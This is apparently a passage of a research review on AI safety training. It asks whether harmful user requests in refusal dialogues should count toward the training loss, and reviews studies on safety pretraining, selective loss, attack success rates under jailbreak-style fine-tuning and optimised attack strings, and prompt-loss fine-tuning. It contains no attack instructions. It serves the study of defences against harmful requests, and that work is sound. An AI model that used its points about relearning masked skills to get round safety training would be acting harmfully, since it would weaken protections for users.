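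Toxicity is also the wrong thing to measure for many requests. Someone can politely ask for help getting into a former partner's account, and a classifier trained on insults may well miss it. The classifier would have to recognise harmful intent, which can depend on a few words at the end, such as "without her noticing". Rathi and Radford built a classifier that can use such words because, unlike the model in training, it reads the text in both directions. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and their classifier reached an F1 score of 0.894 on web text (F1 combines the share of flagged tokens that are correct with the share of relevant tokens that are flagged, and 1 is perfect). It has only a few hundred million parameters, which matters because labelling an entire pretraining corpus with a large model would cost too much.

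*Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) computes its risk score from two reference models, one that has learned harmful patterns and one trained for the useful task. It compares their losses on each token and includes only the tokens that appear both safe and useful in the training loss. This is practical for fine-tuning, but pretraining would require running both models on the whole corpus.

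Rathi and Radford also tested a stricter alternative to masking, replacing the unwanted tokens with a placeholder so that the model couldn't see them either. That may suit medical facts, but it would ruin a refusal dialogue, because the model would learn to refuse without seeing the request.

For dialogues that a developer has written or generated, a speaker mask is easy to apply and nearly exact, so there is little reason to rely on a classifier. For scraped text, a risk mask is the only realistic option. A developer could reasonably combine the two by masking user turns only in refusal dialogues and including them in the loss for ordinary chats. The model would still learn what users say, but mostly from people with harmless questions, and it would come to associate "User:" with them. This would give it a less realistic picture of users, which a developer who wants to simulate attackers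 would have to correct later.

### What the mask misses

Refusals often repeat the request. For example, "I can't help you get into your former partner's e-mail" contains most of what the user asked for. Models that reason before answering may restate the request at even greater length. A speaker mask leaves all of these restatements in the loss because the assistant wrote them.

Exact quotation of the user's request is probably less of a problem than it looks. The request is already in the context, so once the model has learned to copy, it gives the quoted words a high probability and learns little more from them. Copying a request is also a different skill from inventing one. A loose paraphrase is harder to predict, so the model learns more from it.

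An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests a remedy. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on answers about fictional authors and masked the authors' names in the answers. When asked questions that contained the names, the model used an author's name in 4.1 percent of its answers. A model trained on the full answers did so in 34.3 percent, and the original model, which mostly copied names from the questions, did so in 57.5 percent. The model trained with masking tended to write "he" or "she" instead, and 20.8 percent of its answers were fully correct, compared with 28.2 percent after training on the full text. A developer could similarly mask phrases in each refusal that also occur in the request. However, names are short and easy to replace with a pronoun, and a refusal that never mentions what it is refusing may be less useful to the reader.

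A mask also doesn't affect what the model learns from other text or has already learned. *Democratizing AI* (2025) continued training a 405-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia pages, using the goldfish loss to mask half the tokens. Word-for-word recall still rose slightly, and the researchers suspect that the model had already learned the masked tokens in its original pretraining.

A developer can also rewrite the dialogue as an article instead of masking the request. The invented dialogue might become a short piece on why reading a former partner's e-mail is a violation of privacy and often a crime, and how people can secure their own accounts. Maini and colleagues included texts of this kind, which they call Moral Education, alongside their refusal dialogues. An article has no user's turn, so the loss can include every token and the developer can use an unmodified pretraining program.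 The article can still describe what people ask for, but it doesn't give the model practice at making requests or refusing them, because nobody in it does either.

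## Pretraining experiments with refusal dialogues and selective loss

Researchers have pretrained models on refusal dialogues and, in separate experiments, with the loss turned off for harmful text, but apparently no one has combined the two. The experiments with refusal dialogues measure the effect of each dialogue as a whole. The experiments with selective loss measure the effect of keeping harmful text in the model's context without training the model to predict it, but that text came from forums and web pages, not from dialogues between a user and an assistant.

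### How a web page becomes a request

RefuseWeb, from which Maini and colleagues made their Moral Education articles, began as FineWeb pages, which they scored for harm from 0 to 5. A page with slurs, extremist beliefs or detailed references to crime scores 4, and one with hate speech, violent threats or instructions for illegal acts scores 5. Two classifiers scored each page, and the researchers used the higher score because they worried more about missing harmful pages than about false alarms. This method overrates some pages that GPT-4o-mini had judged harmless, so a few of the "harmful" requests in RefuseWeb may come from harmless pages.

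A language model then turned each page that scored 4 or 5 into a dialogue. It was instructed to have the user make a request "containing problematic elements from the original text" and to have the assistant decline without judging the user, explain the problem and suggest an alternative where one made sense. This moves the harmful material from the page into the user's turn. The researchers' main comparison removed the pages themselves from the training data, so if the loss covers the requests, the model still learns to predict some of the removed material in diluted form.

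The researchers replaced the role labels with names and occupations while tokenizing the dialogues. This meant their program had each speaker's role available as it produced the tokens, so it could have built a loss mask in the same step.

It is fairly safe to infer that the training loss included the user requests in the refusal dialogues. Maini and colleagues mention no mask when describing their training setup, and they say they kept the optimisation settings of SmolLM2, an existing series of small models. The code doesn't settle the matter, because their project page marks the training recipes only as "Stay Tuned". The best evidence comes from the follow-up study by Sam and colleagues, which reuses RefuseWeb and shares several researchers with the original. It states that the interventions leave the training loss unchanged, but this statement appears in a passage about a special token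 and doesn't mention user turns.

### What the dialogues changed

To see what each kind of data contributed, Maini and colleagues pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different mixtures. They measured each model's attack success rate after safety fine-tuning and the further training on school mathematics that tends to undo it. Each row after the second adds to the one above it:

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
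|---|---|
| Raw text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rephrased versions of text scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| Plus Moral Education articles | 20.0% |

The model pretrained only on the safest text did worse than the one pretrained on everything. The researchers attribute this to the fact that a model trained without harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. If they are right, this is a reason not to delete harmful requests from a corpus, but not a reason to avoid masking them, because a model still reads a masked request.

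Adding the refusal dialogues lowered the attack success rate by 8.5 percentage points, even though the harmful requests almost certainly counted toward the loss. This figure combines the effects of the requests and the refusals, and the experiment can't separate them. The refusals might have lowered the rate by 12 points while the requests raised it by 3.5, in which case masking the requests out of the loss would have helped. Or the refusals might have lowered it by 6 points and the requests by another 2.5, because learning to predict harmful requests also teaches a model to recognize them.

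The Moral Education experiment does not isolate the effect of the user's side, even though its articles retell the same dialogues without a user's turn. The researchers added the articles to the dialogues instead of replacing the dialogues with them, so the model with the lowest rate had trained on both. Replacing the dialogues would also have removed the examples of an assistant refusing. The paper credits the articles with the largest gain, but by its own figures their 5.1-point reduction is the smallest of the three.

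The added data did little harm to the model's general abilities. The average score on nine standard benchmarks was 42.8 percent with raw text and 42.9 percent with all the additions, although accuracy on school mathematics fell from 7.0 to 4.7 percent. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the requests.

None of these tests put the model in the user's role. The closest was a test of the base models in which the researchers rewrote harmful requests as passages for the model to continue. Continuing a harmful text as its author is closer to the user's position than answering a question is. A base model with ordinary pretraining continued the passages harmfully 44 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for the safety-pretrained model. Given this result, RefuseWeb probably didn't make the model generally prone to writing harmful material. The test doesn't establish what the model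 would write after a user's label, because someone can write a fluent request for malware without being able to write malware.

### Harmful text with a warning attached

The model with the lowest attack success rate in the project was trained directly on harmful text. Maini and colleagues inserted a special warning token at random in about 5 percent of positions in text their classifiers had flagged as unsafe, and never in text the classifiers considered safe. The model therefore learned to predict the token almost only in harmful passages.

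They then used the warning to steer the model during generation. Their method, SafeBeam, keeps several candidate continuations at once. At each step it checks how likely the model is to produce the warning next after each candidate, discards the half most likely to lead to it, and keeps the most fluent of the rest. This addition lowered the attack success rate to 8.4 percent, which is also the main result in the version that Maini and colleagues published at NeurIPS in 2025.

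A model can therefore be trained to predict harmful text and still have a low attack success rate, at least when the text is marked and the decoding method uses the mark. When the researchers left the warning out of pretraining and taught it only in fine-tuning, the rate after the mathematics training was about 30 percent, almost four times as high as when pretraining included the warning. The model apparently has to learn the association early for it to survive later training.

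A role label is a weaker mark because it identifies the speaker and appears on harmless requests too. A developer who wanted to keep the loss on harmful requests could add a warning token to them and steer the model away from it in the same way. The researchers describe the token only as a flag for unsafe content in general, and they didn't test whether it keeps the user's habits out of the assistant's replies.

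### How many requests, and when

The experiments above used safety data throughout pretraining. Sam and colleagues pretrained the same kind of model on 600 billion tokens, with only safe text at first, and varied when they introduced the safety data: at the beginning, after 20 percent of the tokens, after 60 percent, or never.

This design also changes how much the model practices writing harmful requests. A model that starts on refusal dialogues 60 percent of the way through training sees roughly 40 percent as many of them as one that starts immediately. The model that starts later should have been safer if practice on the requests seriously damaged the assistant, and less safe if only the refusals mattered.

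Neither pattern appeared. With ordinary sampling, the base models that started safety data at 20 or 60 percent were the safest, and the one that never had safety data was the least safe. Results for the chat-tuned models were similar. After fine-tuning on mathematics, which is the harder test, starting at 20 percent worked best. With SafeBeam, starting immediately worked best, presumably because it gave the model the most time to learn what the warning token meant.

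The researchers suspect that a model absorbs safety lessons more deeply once it has a grasp of ordinary language. They acknowledge that models given safety data earlier also saw more of it, but note that more safety data did not consistently make a model safer. This weakens any simple account in which each additional dialogue helps or each additional request hurts. It doesn't show how much the requests and refusals each contributed, because the models always saw them together. The models also saw rephrased text, so the study has no model that had refusal dialogues as its only safety data.

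The researchers trained simple classifiers on the models' last-layer activations and found that starting the safety data earlier made harmful text easier to distinguish from safe text. The improvement was slight without the warning token and clearer with it. They also attacked the models with character strings that an algorithm had optimised to defeat refusals. With ordinary sampling, the starting point of the safety data made no noticeable difference to the success of these attacks. A safety benefit seen on plainly worded requests, including any benefit of a mask, may therefore not hold against a more determined attacker.

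### The same text with and without the loss

Isolating the effect of the loss requires holding the text fixed and changing only which tokens count toward it. Wang and colleagues did this with toxic forum posts, using a method they call SLUNG (Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate). They used OLMo 1B, an open model whose pretraining data had been strictly filtered for toxicity. Starting from a checkpoint saved shortly before the end of pretraining, they repeated the last 4 billion tokens of the original run, but replaced some of the documents with Reddit posts that had failed the toxicity filter. These posts made up about 212 million tokens, or 5 percent of the total.

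A classifier had scored every sentence in these posts. Of the 212 million tokens, 97 million sat in harmless sentences, 81 million in possibly toxic ones and 34 million in sentences that were almost certainly toxic. The researchers then trained four versions that treated these groups differently and compared them with the original model. The last column gives each model's perplexity on harmless Reddit posts it had not seen, where lower is better:

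| Version | Treatment of the Reddit text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No Reddit posts added | 18.78 |
| Harmless only | Toxic sentences deleted | 17.19 |
| Full loss | Every token counts | 17.41 |
| Masked | Toxic sentences read but not counted | 17.14 |
| Unlikelihood | Trained against the most toxic sentences | 17.91 |

The comparison between the full-loss and masked versions is the closest thing in pretraining to the missing experiment on user turns. The training data for both versions contained the same kinds of posts, but only the full-loss version was trained to predict the toxic sentences. The researchers trained each version three times, with different orders and selections of posts, so the result is less likely to be due to chance.

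Each model continued 2,000 openings from a standard set of prompts, and an automated service rated the toxicity of the continuations. The full-loss version was significantly more toxic than all the others, while the masked version stayed much closer to the original, which had seen no toxic posts. Since both versions read the same material, most of the difference comes from the loss rather than from having the text in context.

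The paper's abstract slightly overstates the result when it describes the method as adding nothing to toxic output. The original model wrote the least toxic continuations, and in a smaller experiment that varied the amount of toxic text, the masked model's toxicity rose with that amount, though far less than the full-loss model's. This is probably because the classifier misses some toxic sentences and the harmless ones in a hostile thread still have some of its tone. The smaller experiment used a single run for each setting and up to 320 million toxic tokens out of a billion, a much higher share than refusal dialogues usually make up in a corpus.

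The masked model also had to recognise toxic text, or the method would have no advantage over deleting that text from the training data. To test this, the researchers trained simple classifiers on each model's last-layer hidden states to separate toxic comments from others. The masked and unlikelihood versions did best, ahead of even the model trained to generate the toxic sentences. The original model did worst, and adding only harmless Reddit sentences didn't help, so familiarity with Reddit doesn't explain the improvement.

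This last result matters for refusal dialogues because one argument for leaving requests in the loss is that learning to predict them helps a model recognise them. Here, recognition seems to have improved without that training. This fits the argument by Ye and colleagues that predicting the next word and helping to predict later words compete for room in a hidden state.

However, this result is less decisive than it looks because it comes from the last layer. In a transformer, the last layer's output at each token is used only to predict the next token, and later tokens have no access to it. Training with full loss shapes that output over a toxic sentence to predict the next toxic word, which may displace information about whether the sentence is toxic. Masking removes most of that pressure. The full-loss model could therefore represent toxicity just as well in its middle layers but retain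 less of that information in the last one. Classifiers trained on the middle layers would show whether this is the case.

Masking did not measurably worsen the model's predictions of ordinary text. All four trained versions had a perplexity of 10.82 or 10.83 on documents from OLMo's usual data. On harmless Reddit posts, the masked version did as well as the version with the toxic sentences deleted, and slightly better than the full-loss version, although fewer of its Reddit tokens counted toward the loss. The unlikelihood version did worse on these posts than the other three. Training against toxic sentences seems to have made it slightly less likely to write like a Reddit user at all. With user turns, the equivalent side effect would be a model that predicts ordinary questions badly because they resemble harmful ones.

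Nearly every developer fine-tunes a model after pretraining, which could erase these differences. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned each version on 150,000 examples of instructions and answers. Recognition improved in all of them, and the masked and unlikelihood versions still offered the best combinations of high recognition and low toxicity. The choice of loss during the last 4 billion tokens of pretraining therefore still had an effect after a modest amount of later training.

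### From forum posts to user turns

The basic mechanism should carry over, because it depends on which tokens count toward the loss, not on their content. A model trained with the loss switched off on harmful requests should get much less practice at writing them, but it should still learn to recognise them from the refusals that follow.

In one respect, refusal dialogues suit selective loss better than Reddit threads do. A model trained with the loss masked on harmful text learns about that text only by predicting later tokens that count towards the loss. On Reddit, those tokens may be a joke or a change of subject, and there may be none if the rest of the thread is also toxic. In a refusal dialogue, they are always a reply whose content depends on the harm in the request, so recognising that harm helps the model predict the reply in every dialogue.

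The measurements transfer less well, because Wang and colleagues counted rude and hateful language, and many harmful requests are polite. Their prompts were openings of ordinary passages with no user label before them, so they would not reveal a tendency to write harmful requests only in the user's position. They also did not test whether the models complied with harmful requests. They leave resistance to jailbreaks for future work, along with applying the method from the start of pretraining, where a developer can control everything the model reads.

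Another difference is that the classifier chose toxic sentences one at a time, so a typical post had harmless sentences that still counted toward the loss. A speaker mask removes the user's whole turn. The researchers' experiment with the names of invented authors shows why this could matter a good deal.

In that experiment, the unmodified model copied names from the questions 57.5 percent of the time. Masking the names reduced the share of answers that used one to 4.1 percent, and an unlikelihood loss on the names reduced it to 1.5 percent. Masking thus nearly eliminated a behavior the model already had, even though masking a token trains the model neither to produce it nor to avoid it.

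The tokens that still counted toward the loss probably explain this. Suppose that 70 of 100 training answers open with the author's name and 30 with "he" or "she". If every token counts, a model that fits the data perfectly opens with a name 70 percent of the time. If the names are masked, only the 30 pronoun openings count, so the model learns to open with a pronoun every time. When asked what the invented author Roshni Rahman is best known for, the model trained with masked names did begin its answer with "She".

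A masked user turn offers no such alternative. If refusal dialogues are the only chats in the corpus, the loss excludes everything the user says after the label. The mask then stops the dialogues from adding to the problem, but the model goes on predicting whatever it picked up elsewhere. If the corpus also contains ordinary chats with the loss on both sides, their harmless requests provide the alternative, as the pronouns did. This is another reason to mask the user's turns only in refusal dialogues, though the experiment with names supports it only by analogy.

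Suppressing the names lowered the share of fully correct answers from 28 percent to 21 percent with the mask and 22 percent with the unlikelihood loss. The unmodified model scored 3.5 percent, so both selective methods kept most of the gain from training. The difference between the two methods is smaller than the variation across three runs. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers checked its grades against their own judgement on only 15 of them, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. A refusal depends on fewer facts, and a small loss of accuracy about the request would matter mainly when the assistant has to explain which part of it is the problem.

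### What a mask does to later refusals

Wang and colleagues changed only the final part of pretraining. Rathi and Radford applied their filters for medical text from the start, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared masking the medical tokens, replacing them, and deleting whole documents.

Filtering by token removed more medical knowledge for the same reduction in biology, a neighbouring subject the researchers wanted to keep. It also worked better in larger models. In the largest, replacing the tokens raised the loss on medical text so much that a model trained on unfiltered data could match it with less than a seven-thousandth of the computing power. When documents were deleted instead, matching the filtered model took about a thirtieth of the computing power. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance, while their scores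 in unrelated subjects held up. A model can evidently read a lot of masked medical text without learning enough medicine to pass an exam.

In a later, more relevant test, the researchers fine-tuned their largest models to refuse health questions and answer everything else, then tried them on new questions of both kinds. The model whose medical tokens they had replaced refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, while the masked model refused them slightly less often than the unfiltered one. Both of these models still answered ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

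The slight drop is unwelcome for anyone hoping that a mask will make an assistant safer. It comes from an experiment that directly compares pretraining with full loss and pretraining with a mask, each followed by training to refuse. It also fits poorly with the Reddit result, in which masking improved recognition.

The drop is limited evidence because it was small and because refusing to discuss a red eye does not depend on noticing harm. Rathi and Radford suggest that refusal is easy for the model with replaced tokens because medical words are unfamiliar to it, so it only has to separate words it has trained on from words it hasn't. Masking removes this shortcut because the model still sees the masked words as input. Harmful requests consist mostly of everyday words, so unfamiliarity would be a poor guide to harm with either method.

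The model also had less reason to work out what the masked text meant in their experiment. A medical article is about medicine nearly all the way through, so little of what follows a masked sentence often counts toward the loss. In a refusal dialogue, the refusal comes right after the masked request and does count. I therefore expect the model to learn more from masked requests than from masked medical text, but the Reddit and medical results together don't settle whether the effect on refusals is positive or negative.

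The filtered models could tell medical text from other text almost as well as the unfiltered model, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. But they also struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. An assistant needs this kind of finer distinction if it has to refuse some requests on a subject and answer others. Refusal dialogues may teach it anyway, since a refusal that includes an explanation has to reflect which kind of harm the user asked for.

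A mask is also easier to undo than replacement. The researchers fine-tuned their filtered models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered model, as someone who had downloaded the weights might do. They compared the results with RMU, a method that tries to scramble dangerous knowledge in an already trained model. At the largest size, undoing the mask took 3 times as much text as undoing RMU, while undoing replacement took 13 times as much as undoing RMU. The masked model had processed the medical text during pretraining and the replacement model had not, which probably explains the roughly fourfold difference between them.

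Harmful requests would presumably be even easier to relearn, because they need little specialist knowledge. Masking the user's turns can therefore keep a model from writing attack prompts by default, but someone with the weights could soon train it to write them.

When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of their classifier's labels, the first few errors did the most damage, and further errors added progressively less. A speaker mask on generated dialogues makes almost no such errors, but similar requests left unmasked elsewhere in the corpus would act like mislabelled tokens. By analogy, even a modest number of them could undo much of the mask's effect.

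They also warn against judging a mask by the loss alone, because the mask directly affects it. They therefore tested their largest models on exam questions and open-ended health questions as well. Similarly, masking user turns will almost certainly raise a model's loss on harmful requests, but that doesn't show how often the model would write one, or whether its behaviour as the assistant has changed.

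## Fine-tuning experiments with loss on the prompt

In fine-tuning, unlike pretraining, researchers have trained models on the same prompts and responses with and without loss on the prompt. Three studies from 2024 and 2025 did this with hundreds of models. They used ordinary instructions, not harmful requests, and tested whether prompt loss makes a better assistant. Their results are therefore better evidence of how masking the user's turn might make an assistant worse than of the danger of training on that turn.

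### A setting that OpenAI removed

Until January 2024, OpenAI let customers who fine-tuned its models choose how much the prompt counted toward the loss. The default weight was 0.01, compared with 1 for the response. OpenAI claimed in its documentation that a small weight could stabilise training when responses were short. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, found no published test of this claim and ran one.

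They fine-tuned two seven-billion-parameter models, LLaMA 1 and LLaMA 2, on three versions of Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers. They trained each model on each version with ten prompt weights from 0 to 1, for 60 runs in total, and tested every resulting model on 13 benchmarks. Responses averaged 3.3 and 7.8 times the prompt length in two of the versions, and about a twelfth of the prompt length in the third.

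With long responses, the researchers found no significant relationship between the prompt weight and performance. With short responses, performance rose with the weight and then fell, and their fitted curve peaks at a weight of about 0.24. That peak is an average over benchmarks with very different patterns. On four benchmarks with multiple-choice questions or short answers, the best weights were between 0.01 and 0.1, and tuning the weight raised scores by less than two percentage points. On the two benchmarks with long answers, scores kept rising until the weight was close to 1, and the gain was about 20 points.

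The way Huerta-Enochian and Ko made the short-response data probably explains much of the larger gain. They reversed exchanges with long answers, so the prompt contained an AI's answer and the model had to give the question behind it. Loss on these prompts therefore gave the model practice at writing full answers. They suggest that the models learned from the prompts how to generate text. A harmful request contains none of the assistant's prose, so loss on it can't help in this way.

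They also rejected OpenAI's explanation, because small prompt weights made the training loss fluctuate more rather than less. Small weights kept the model closer to its pretrained state, while larger ones reduced memorisation of the training responses. The researchers then compared prompt loss with four other ways of limiting overfitting (fitting the training examples so closely that performance on new ones suffers). With LLaMA 2, prompt loss scored 0.894 and the best alternative 0.837 after every benchmark was rescaled to the same range, but on the plain average of the benchmark scores they got 0.537 and 0.541. The researchers prefer the rescaled score because a few benchmarks dominate the plain average, but rescaling also makes a two-point difference on one benchmark look as large as a 20-point difference on another. They ran each setting with only one random seed, so small differences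 may be due to chance.

Refusal dialogues fall between the extremes that the main experiment tested. The invented dialogue has a response twice as long as its prompt. In a further test on UltraFeedback and Dolly, where the ratios of response length to prompt length are 1.8 and 0.8, performance tended to rise weakly with the prompt weight. Huerta-Enochian and Ko also fitted a model that predicts the best weight from this ratio. For a ratio of 2, it predicts a best weight of 0.24 across all benchmarks, and from 2.5 upward it predicts that the weight makes almost no difference. The Jais safety examples are well inside that range, with refusals nearly six times as long as their prompts. The researchers describe these predictions as an exercise, since they are based on variants of a single dataset.

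### Long prompts and short answers

Later in 2024, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, compared full prompt loss with none. They left the role labels out of the loss in both cases. Their main experiment fine-tuned LLaMA 2 with seven billion parameters on seven datasets. The table gives the change in percentage points when the loss covered the prompt as well as the response:

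| Dataset | Prompt length / response length | Average of 18 language tasks | AlpacaEval win rate | Safety and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less MMLU Chat | 26.3 | +0.66 | +5.36 | −2.80 |
| Less Tydiqa | 5.9 | +0.49 | +4.98 | −1.00 |
| Less BBH ICL | 3.3 | +0.87 | +7.95 | +8.27 |
| Alpagasus Dolly 3k | 0.64 | +2.37 | +1.69 | +1.59 |
| Alpagasus Alpaca 5k | 0.57 | +2.18 | +3.23 | −3.12 |
| Alpagasus Dolly 9k | 0.30 | +2.46 | +9.23 | +1.31 |
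| LIMA | 0.09 | +0.81 | −0.12 | +0.16 |

The AlpacaEval win rate is the share of test questions on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to an older OpenAI model's. Including loss on the prompt more than doubled this rate for Less MMLU Chat, from a very low 4.4 percent to 9.8 percent.

Shi and colleagues conclude that prompt loss helps most when prompts are long and responses short, or when there are few training examples. On AlpacaEval, it helped more with a set of scientific texts, whose prompts were 24.7 times as long as the responses, than with Tülu V2, a large general collection whose prompts were about half as long as the responses. They then drew samples of different sizes from Tülu V2, keeping the prompts about 10 times as long as the responses, and found that prompt loss helped more with smaller samples.

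The length ratio is at best a rough guide to whether prompt loss would help with refusal dialogues. These usually have short requests and longer replies, so the ratio predicts little gain. LIMA fits that prediction, because its responses are about ten times as long as its prompts and its win rate didn't improve. But Alpagasus Dolly 9k had the largest gain in win rate of all seven datasets, even though its prompts average 17 tokens and its responses 57, similar to the lengths in the Jais safety examples. On the 18 language tasks the pattern is reversed, with the three largest gains in datasets whose prompts are shorter than their responses.

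The researchers attribute the benefit to less overfitting, and their evidence is fairly good. They measured the loss on responses alone for models trained on LIMA. The model trained with prompt loss had a slightly higher loss on the training examples (1.45 against 1.37) but a lower loss on new examples from Tülu V2 (1.17 against 1.32). On all seven datasets, the models trained with prompt loss also copied less from the training responses when given the training prompts again.

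The "Safety and helpfulness" column doesn't settle the question about harm. With prompt loss, scores rose on four datasets and fell on three. The average change is +0.6 points, but it is −0.6 without Less BBH ICL. The baseline for that dataset's 8.27-point rise is also odd. The model trained on it without prompt loss scored within 0.13 points of the untuned LLaMA 2 in five of the six task categories, including safety and helpfulness, although its AlpacaEval win rate had risen from almost nothing to 36 percent. Either the fine-tuning hardly affected those categories or there is an error in the table.

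The column combines tests of truthfulness, recognising hateful statements and ethical judgement. None of these measures whether a model refuses a harmful request, and none requires it to write one. Shi and colleagues warn that training on toxic instructions may lead to undesirable outputs, but they didn't test this.

### Every combination of two weights

Chatterjee and colleagues varied the weights of both the prompt and the response. Six values for each weight give 35 usable combinations, since at least one weight has to be above zero. The researchers tried every combination with five base models of one to eight billion parameters and three datasets, producing 525 fine-tuned models. They averaged each model's scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and conversation.

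The usual setting, a prompt weight of 0 and a response weight of 1, did not have the best average in any of the 15 pairings of a model and a dataset. Full weight on both, which is how pretraining treats a dialogue, had the best average in one. The researchers conclude that both common choices are poor and recommend a low to moderate prompt weight with a moderate to high response weight.

The first result is weaker than it sounds. Suppose all 35 settings were equally good and luck alone decided which came first. The usual setting would then miss first place in all 15 pairings with probability

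$$\left(\frac{34}{35}\right)^{15} \approx 0.65$$

The more detailed results are somewhat better for masking. Counting each benchmark separately gives 75 cases. The best prompt weight was above zero in 43 of them and zero in the other 32. Chance would have produced about 11 such cases, because only 5 of the 35 settings have a prompt weight of zero. A full response weight was best in only 18 cases.

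Compared with the usual loss, the best setting raised the average score by a reported 6.55 percent across the 15 pairings, but the gains were uneven. Six pairings gained between 10 and 20 percent, while the other nine gained less than 5. One row of the results, for Gemma 2 with two billion parameters trained on Alpaca, also contains an inconsistency. It lists a gain of 1.04 percent, but its scores, 48.85 and 50.87, differ by 4.1 percent. If the scores are right, the overall average gain should be only slightly higher, at about 6.8 percent.

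The best setting for Mistral 7B on Tülu V2 had a prompt weight of zero, so it differed from the usual setting only in a lower response weight, which scales down the entire loss by a constant factor. Optimisers of the Adam family largely cancel such a factor. If the researchers used one, most of the 1.57 percent gain is probably chance, and other gains this small may be too.

The large gains are harder to dismiss. With the usual loss, Mistral 7B scored 53.24 after training on Alpaca and 63.69 after training on Tülu V2. A prompt weight of 0.6 and a response weight of 0.4 raised the Alpaca score to 64.02. It seems that ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca damaged the model, or at least taught it less than Tülu V2 did, and that the new loss weights made up the difference.

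A later step in the study comes closer to a fair test of chosen weights. The researchers trained all the models further on pairs of better and worse answers. The gain over the usual loss was 8.01 percent when they picked the best weights again after this training, but 2.44 percent when they kept the weights that had scored best before it. Part of the difference may be real, because the best weights can change between stages, but picking the best of 35 candidates after seeing their scores also inflates the measured gain.

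This study seems to contradict the two earlier ones on length. The best prompt weight was higher when responses were long relative to prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.50. But that correlation is based on only three datasets, and random orderings of three items would give 0.50 or higher half the time, so it is weak evidence against the earlier studies.

### Effects that cross between the turns

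Two of Chatterjee and colleagues' findings are more relevant to refusal dialogues than which weights worked best. In some runs, they gave the response a weight of zero and trained only on the prompts. Models trained this way on Tülu V2 beat their base versions on every benchmark except AlpacaEval. On the two smaller datasets, the models improved mostly at following precise instructions.

Training a model on one side of a dialogue can therefore change how it behaves on the other. With ordinary instructions, the change was an improvement. This makes it more plausible that loss on harmful requests also affects the assistant's behavior, but because the prompts tested were harmless, the results don't show whether that effect would be good or bad.

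The researchers also measured the probabilities that three models assigned to the prompts in Tülu V2. Fine-tuning with loss only on the responses made the prompts less probable than under the base model. Training on the responses evidently changes the model's predictions about users, even when the user's turn is masked. If a developer pretrains on refusal dialogues with full loss and then fine-tunes with the usual mask, fine-tuning may weaken some of what pretraining taught the model about writing requests. However, the measurement covers ordinary prompts, so it doesn't establish that harmful ones also became less probable.

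Chatterjee and colleagues suspect that this decline in a model's ability to predict prompts harms its understanding of instructions. They also found that models trained with the usual loss were often more sensitive than others to spelling errors, rewording and format changes that didn't alter a prompt's meaning. Attackers use rewording to get past refusals, so reducing this sensitivity would be useful for safety. But the test used ordinary Alpaca prompts, and the most consistent improvement came from lowering the response weight, which a developer can do without training the model to write requests.

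### Why the gains may not carry over

Including the prompt in the loss can reduce overfitting without teaching the model anything useful about prompts. In Less MMLU Chat, the average prompt has 217 tokens and the average response has 8. If the training program averages the loss over all tokens included in it, adding the prompt cuts each response token's weight to about 4 percent of what it was. The prompts then dominate the updates, and the model has less opportunity to memorise the responses. This explanation fits Chatterjee and colleagues' preference for moderate response weights and the copying that Shi and colleagues measured.

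This benefit mostly disappears in pretraining, because the web pages, books and code in each batch already keep the model from overfitting to the refusals. Fine-tuning also often repeats a small dataset several times, which encourages memorisation. Chatterjee and colleagues trained on LIMA's roughly 1,000 examples for five epochs, and Shi and colleagues for ten. A developer with a large set of refusal dialogues may need to use each only once in pretraining.

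Shi and colleagues also tried to reduce overfitting without prompt loss, by penalising the model for departing from the base model's predictions. For the model trained on Alpagasus Dolly 9k, this raised the average on the 18 language tasks from 45.5 to 49.3. But it cut the win rate on a harder version of AlpacaEval from 2.28 to 0.04 percent, which means that the model had almost stopped following instructions. Prompt loss therefore has an advantage over some other ways of reducing overfitting in fine-tuning, but pretraining on refusal dialogues largely avoids that problem.

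Masking harmful requests in pretraining is unlikely to reduce a model's general ability much. The quality gains from training on the prompt depend on conditions that seldom hold for refusal dialogues in pretraining. Where prompts and responses are similar in length, as in Alpagasus Dolly 9k, the gains may come from less overfitting to a small dataset. None of the three studies measured how readily a model writes a harmful request, so they don't show how much masking would improve safety.

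### Training on the response alone

Two further studies from 2024 removed the prompt altogether, rather than only masking its loss. This method, called response tuning, trains the model on just an assistant label followed by a response. The model can learn what good responses look like, but the training doesn't connect them to requests.

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, applied response tuning to the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 and OLMo, using the 1,030 responses in LIMA. They compared these models with ones trained on the same responses together with their prompts. Equally good models would each win 50 percent of the comparisons. The response-tuned LLaMA 2 won 43.3 percent and the response-tuned OLMo 43.7 percent, while the untuned base models won 2.4 and 4.7 percent.

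Base models could apparently match responses to requests before fine-tuning. Hewitt and colleagues tested whether a model gave a higher probability to the right response than to one taken from another exchange. The base LLaMA 2 did so 80.4 percent of the time, compared with 77.4 percent for the version fine-tuned on prompts and responses. But the base model did not reliably answer requests. Given a request for one recipe, it might continue with a request for another, and so keep writing as the user.

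A possible objection is that responses often restate the request, so the training data still contains it. Hewitt and colleagues estimate that somewhat less than 10 percent of LIMA's responses begin with such a restatement. They removed these as well as they could and trained OLMo again, and the win rate was still 43.3 percent.

An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, extended the idea to refusals. They mixed 100, 200 or 500 refusals with 1,000 ordinary responses, again without any requests, and fine-tuned four base models on the mixtures. They tested the models on unsafe requests from four public datasets, and another language model judged whether each reply was a refusal. The judge had correctly classified 98 percent of 120 trial replies, half of which the researchers had chosen because they were hard to classify.

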